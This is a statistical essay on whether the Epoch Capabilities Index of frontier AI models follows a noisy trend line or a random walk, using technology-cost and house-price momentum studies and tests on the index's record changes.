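A straight line fitted to the frontier up to November 2025 was more than 12 points off the score that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a year later. A miss this large would be surprising if deviations from the trend soon disappeared. It would be less surprising if each deviation persisted and later ones added to it, because the index could then end up far from any straight line without a change in the underlying pace.

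### A noisy line and a random walk

In a straight line with independent noise, each value misses the line by a fresh amount e:

index(t) = a + b × t + e(t)

In a random walk with trend, each value builds on the previous one:

index(t) = index(t − 1) + b + n(t)

Both grow by b per period on average. Suppose b is 15 points a year, the trend line stands at 150, and a new model scores 155. If the noisy line is right, the extra five points won't last, so the forecast for next year is 165. If the random walk is right, they are permanent and the forecast is 170. (Anthropic's view of Claude Mythos Preview, as a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper, amounts to a random walk with one large step.)

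The correlation between successive changes can distinguish variation around a fixed line from a random walk. Around a fixed line, evenly spaced changes have a correlation of −1/2 because each pair shares a middle value, just as consecutive changes on one benchmark share a noisy middle score. In a random walk, the correlation is zero. A positive correlation would mean that fast progress tends to continue.

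The forecast intervals differ even more. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive the error variance of a random-walk forecast:

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of one period's change, τ is the number of periods ahead, and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from new changes accumulating, and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the trend. The table compares the two models for an invented index with 13 quarterly values, whose changes have a standard deviation of three points.

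| Quarters ahead | Forecast error, noisy line | Forecast error, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 4 | 2.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 12 | 3.6 points | 14.7 points |

The two models hardly differ over one quarter, but over three years the random walk's error is four times as large.

If neighbouring changes have a correlation of ρ and more distant ones are uncorrelated, the variance of the accumulated noise grows about 1 + 2ρ times as fast as in a random walk. At ρ = 0.3, it grows about 1.6 times as fast. At ρ = −1/2, it doesn't grow, as happens when the index is a straight line plus independent noise.

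Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and solar panels. They repeatedly picked a past date, estimated a trend from the five yearly changes before it, and forecast the costs after it. The random walk's forecasts were more accurate on average than those from a fitted trend line, especially over short horizons. Successive changes tended to be positively correlated.

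They needed to pool many technologies to find this because a single series often had only 15 or 20 points, too few for the usual tests of whether shocks are permanent. Their estimates of the correlation parameter for individual technologies ranged from −1 to 1. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) handles the same problem by using the average of the individual estimates for every technology.

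Some of the positive correlation may come from how costs are recorded. Many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year gives successive changes a correlation of about 0.25 even when the underlying steps are independent. A capability index averaged by quarter would have the same problem. An index filled in with straight lines between records would too, since neighbouring days would then share the same slope.

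### Momentum in house prices

Economists have run this kind of test on repeat-sales indices, because house prices should be close to a random walk if buyers and sellers use all the available information. In *The Efficiency of the Market for Single Family Homes*, Case and Shiller (1988) tested this on the house sales in four cities that they had used for their index. After adjusting for inflation, they found that a city-wide price change in one year tended to be followed the next year by a change in the same direction, a quarter to a half as large.

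The two regressions for each city gave eight coefficients, all positive, from 0.19 to 0.50. The evidence against independence was strongest in Chicago and San Francisco and weak in Atlanta. Each regression had 58 or 59 quarterly observations, but these were overlapping yearly changes from less than 15 years, so they contained much less information than 58 or 59 independent observations would.

This momentum did little to help predict the price of a particular house. Yearly changes in individual prices have a standard deviation close to 15%, and regressions on past index changes never explained more than 4% of their variance. A capability index could likewise have real momentum and still poorly predict the next score on any one benchmark.

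### False correlation from errors in the index

Regressing each change in an index on the previous change would be the obvious test, but errors in the index can create a correlation that isn't there. Case and Shiller show this with two houses, which can just as well be two benchmarks. Suppose one benchmark has scores in periods 0 and 1, and the other has scores in periods 0 and 2. The index then has these two changes:

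- from period 0 to 1, the change on the first benchmark;
- from period 1 to 2, the change on the second benchmark minus the change on the first.

If the first benchmark's change is 0.3 too high by chance, the index rises 0.3 too much in one period and 0.3 too little in the next. If the pairs are equally noisy, the errors in the index's two changes have a correlation of −0.71.

False correlation can also be positive. For example, three benchmarks might have scores in periods 0 and 3, 1 and 3, and 0 and 2, respectively. The index change from period 0 to 1 is then the first benchmark's change minus the second's, and the index change from period 2 to 3 is the first's minus the third's. The first benchmark's error shifts both index changes in the same direction, so they have a correlation of 0.5 even though they aren't consecutive.

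A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence of a random walk. An earlier study concluded that Vancouver property prices followed one, but Case and Shiller objected that its index used a single sale per month. The noise in such an index would by itself produce negative correlation, which could have hidden real momentum.

To fix this, they randomly split the houses into two halves and built a separate index from each. They then regressed the change in one index on the previous year's change in the other. The noise in the two indices comes from different houses, so it no longer creates a correlation between the two sides of the regression.

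Noise still biases the estimated slope towards zero. To see how much, Case and Shiller also regressed one half's change on the other half's change in the same year, where noise-free indices would give a slope of 1. The slope was 0.87 in Chicago and 0.61 in San Francisco. The corresponding San Francisco regression on the previous year's change had a slope of 0.26. Dividing that by 0.61 suggests that the true persistence was nearer 0.42.

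*Information Diffusion in the Perth Housing Market* (Costello, 1998) repeated the exercise in Australia. With quarterly changes, the two halves agreed closely (a same-period slope of 0.96), and each change was followed by another about half as large. With monthly changes, the same-period slope fell to 0.48. A runs test, which counts streaks of rises or falls, rejected independence for the quarterly index but not for the monthly one. Costello thinks the monthly changes looked independent only because they were noisy.

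Case and Shiller's second remedy was to use the index on only one side of the regression. They predicted each house's price change from an index built only from data before that house's first sale. The coefficients were similar in size but generally not significant. The latest values of such an index are its least reliable. With data up to the second quarter of 1980, San Francisco prices appeared to have fallen 6.2% in that quarter, but with data up to 1986, they appeared to have risen 2.5%.

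### Splitting the benchmarks

For a capability index, the analyst would divide the benchmarks at random into two halves, fit an index to each, and read both indices at the same dates. The next step is to regress the change in one on the previous change in the other, then swap them. With only 41 benchmarks in the ECI, a single split could be unlucky, so it makes sense to average over many. (Counting the splits as independent evidence would be a mistake, because they reuse the same scores.)

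The separation is less complete than it is for houses, because two houses rarely share an error, while both halves of the benchmarks test the same AI models. If a developer ran all its tests of a model with a generous setup, both indices are too high for that model and show too small a gain at the next one.

Suppose true changes between models have a variance of 4. Each half-index has an error variance of 1 that is its own and another 1 that it shares with the other half. The false slope is then

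−1 / (4 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) = −0.125

In an index built from all the benchmarks, the separate errors would partly average out, and the false slope would be −0.21. Splitting the benchmarks removes less than half of that false slope. The shared error also makes the diagnostic look better than it should, because the same-period slope would be 0.75 even though only half the variance in each half-index's changes is real.

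Putting scores from different testers in different halves would remove some of this shared error, but there may not be enough testers to do that. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* says any dated forecast has to account for dependence on shared sources. Splitting the scores also doesn't remove the error from leaked questions if a model's training data contained the questions in both halves.

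### Changes over uneven gaps

House price indices have a value every quarter, but new frontier models arrive at irregular dates. In a random walk, the variance of a change grows in proportion to the gap, for the same reason as the drift part of a pair's variance. Dividing by the square root of the gap therefore puts all the changes on one scale:

scaled change = (change − trend × gap) / √gap

If the random walk is right, the scaled changes are independent and have the same variance. Three tests can check this.

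The lag correlation is the sum of the products of each scaled change and the next, divided by the sum of the squared scaled changes. If the n changes are independent, its standard error is about 1/√n.

A variance ratio compares the variance per unit of time over short and long spans. The analyst squares each change's departure from the trend, divides by the time between the two measurements, and averages the results. The same calculation is then done for the sum of every two consecutive changes, using their combined time. For a random walk, the second average divided by the first should be about 1. Momentum raises the ratio because departures in the same direction reinforce each other, while measurement noise lowers it because the noise doesn't grow with the span.

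A permutation test shuffles the scaled changes many times and recomputes either statistic after each shuffle. It doesn't assume that the changes are normally distributed, which helps when one or two are much larger than the rest.

### The ECI records from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

Epoch AI's December 2025 table contains 13 records from GPT-4 onwards, which give 12 changes. The index rose from 125.80 to 153.99 in 980 days, or 10.5 points a year. If the index follows a random walk, the best estimate of its trend uses only the first and last records, as here. The last column gives each scaled change in standard deviations.

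| New record | Gap in days | Change | Expected change | Scaled change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 0.77 | 10.13 | −1.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40 | 0.68 | 1.15 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 3.99 | 0.32 | 2.23 |
| o1-mini | 111 | 4.11 | 3.19 | 0.18 |
| o1 | 96 | 5.85 | 2.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 113 | 1.75 | 3.25 | −0.28 |
| o3 | 7 | 2.73 | 0.20 | 1.93 |
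| o3-pro | 55 | 1.99 | 1.58 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 1.25 | 1.67 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.33 | 1.75 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 3.66 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

The lag correlation is −0.004, with a standard error of 0.29. Across all possible orders of these twelve values, the correlation averages 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so by this measure the observed order is typical of a random one.

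If all the noise is a random walk, one year's change has a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Dividing by the square root of the 2.68 years covered gives the trend a standard error of 5.8 points a year and a 95% interval from −2 to 23. An ordinary straight line fitted to the same 13 records has a slope of 12.7 points a year with a standard error of 1.3, less than a quarter of the random-walk figure.

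The two models also differ on whether Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 is unusually high. Extending the line a year beyond Gemini 3 Pro gives 165, with a 90% interval from 157 to 173, so 174 is just outside the range. The random walk gives 164.5, with an interval from 145 to 184, which includes 174. The record is therefore good evidence of acceleration only if deviations from the trend usually fade.

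### Two suspiciously large jumps

The random walk fits badly in one respect. The two largest scaled changes fall on the two shortest gaps, 7 and 11 days. If the size of a scaled change were unrelated to gap length, the probability of this would be 1 in 66. That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was chosen after looking at the data. Each of the two changes is about four times the standard deviation of the other ten.

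Measurement noise explains this easily. An error of two points is as likely over a week as over a year, but dividing by the square root of the gap makes it look much larger over the week. For example, the change leading up to Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.5 points below the trend and the change after it was 2.5 points above, as one would expect if the model's score were too low. Over the combined 120 days, the index rose 4.5 points when the trend predicted 3.5, which is an unremarkable difference.

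The variance ratio detects this pattern. It is 0.41, nearly two standard deviations below its average of 1.03 over all orderings of the changes. The lag correlation misses the pattern because each short gap is next to a gap of over 100 days. Scaling magnifies the error in the short gap and shrinks the same error in the long one, so the product of the two scaled errors stays small.

Epoch AI's September 2026 edition largely removes the two jumps. It lists the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 127.2 and the September 2024 version at 132.7. The December table had a single entry for the model at 132.3, dated May, so Epoch AI had probably attached the later version's scores to the earlier date. In the new edition, the May version never held the record. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro has also moved from 9 April to 31 March 2025, which lengthens the 7-day gap to 16 days.

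(The correction affects the growth rates on either side of GPT-5 as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet now does hold the record at its release, so there is no longer a reason to start the earlier period from Gemini 1.5 Pro. That leaves the 7% increase in pace rather than the 29% one.)

Merging the two series of records in the new edition gives 18 records up to June 2026. The trend is 11.2 points a year, and its random-walk standard error has fallen to 2.9. The lag correlation is −0.03, still close to zero.

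### How a change of slope hides the noise

A change of slope can look like momentum. If growth speeds up halfway through a series, most of the early changes are below the overall average and most of the later ones are above it. Neighbouring changes then tend to be on the same side of the average, even when their deviations from the trend in each half are independent.

This seems to have cancelled the negative correlation from measurement noise in the ECI. Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of curves favoured separate trends for reasoning models and other models, and its later edition puts the reasoning trend at 14 points a year. Restricting the test to the 13 records from o1-mini onwards changes the lag correlation from −0.03 to −0.52, very close to the −1/2 expected from a straight line with measurement noise.

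This is the best evidence in these data that records scatter around a line instead of drifting away from it, but it isn't strong. The standard error is 0.29, and the starting point comes from a split that Epoch AI made after it knew how reasoning models had turned out. Whether records scatter or drift also matters a good deal for how precisely we can estimate the growth rate. The slope of a line through those 13 records has a standard error of 0.6 points a year, compared with 3.5 for the random-walk trend.

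Epoch AI's own forecast from those records assumes a noisy line. It refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the scatter of the records around each fitted line. For 12 November 2026 this gives 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A random walk fitted to the same records gives 168.8, with an interval from 162.8 to 174.9. Five months is too short for the choice of model to matter much, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is near the top of both ranges. (Its score comes from a later edition of the index, so the comparison is approximate.)

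### Records and small samples

Records can only rise, but neither model accounts for this. The random walk's interval for November 2026 started at 145, although the record had already reached 154. The tests also treat the gaps between records as fixed, when they depend on the scores. A long gap tends to follow a lucky record, as GPT-4's may have been. Reading the index at fixed dates would at least keep the gaps from depending on the scores, though many of the changes would then be zero.

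The scaled changes have equal variance only if the noise stays the same size throughout. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also had more variable yearly changes. If AI behaves similarly, changes would become more variable as the trend sped up, and the later changes would dominate all three tests.

Twelve changes are also too few for a reliable test. The lag correlation would have to be above about 0.57 or below about -0.57 to be significant at the 5% level. A true correlation of 0.3, typical of Case and Shiller's cities, would produce such a result less than one time in five. Having an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 87 changes, which would take 19 years to record at the pace of the December table.

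Pooling is the quickest way to get more data. Farmer and Lafond pooled 53 technologies, and Case and Shiller (1990), in *Forecasting Prices and Excess Returns in the Housing Market*, combined their four cities in one regression to reduce the standard errors. The AI equivalent would be a separate series for each developer, with its own trend but a common correlation. Developers share benchmarks and adopt each other's methods, so five such series would contain less information than five independent ones.
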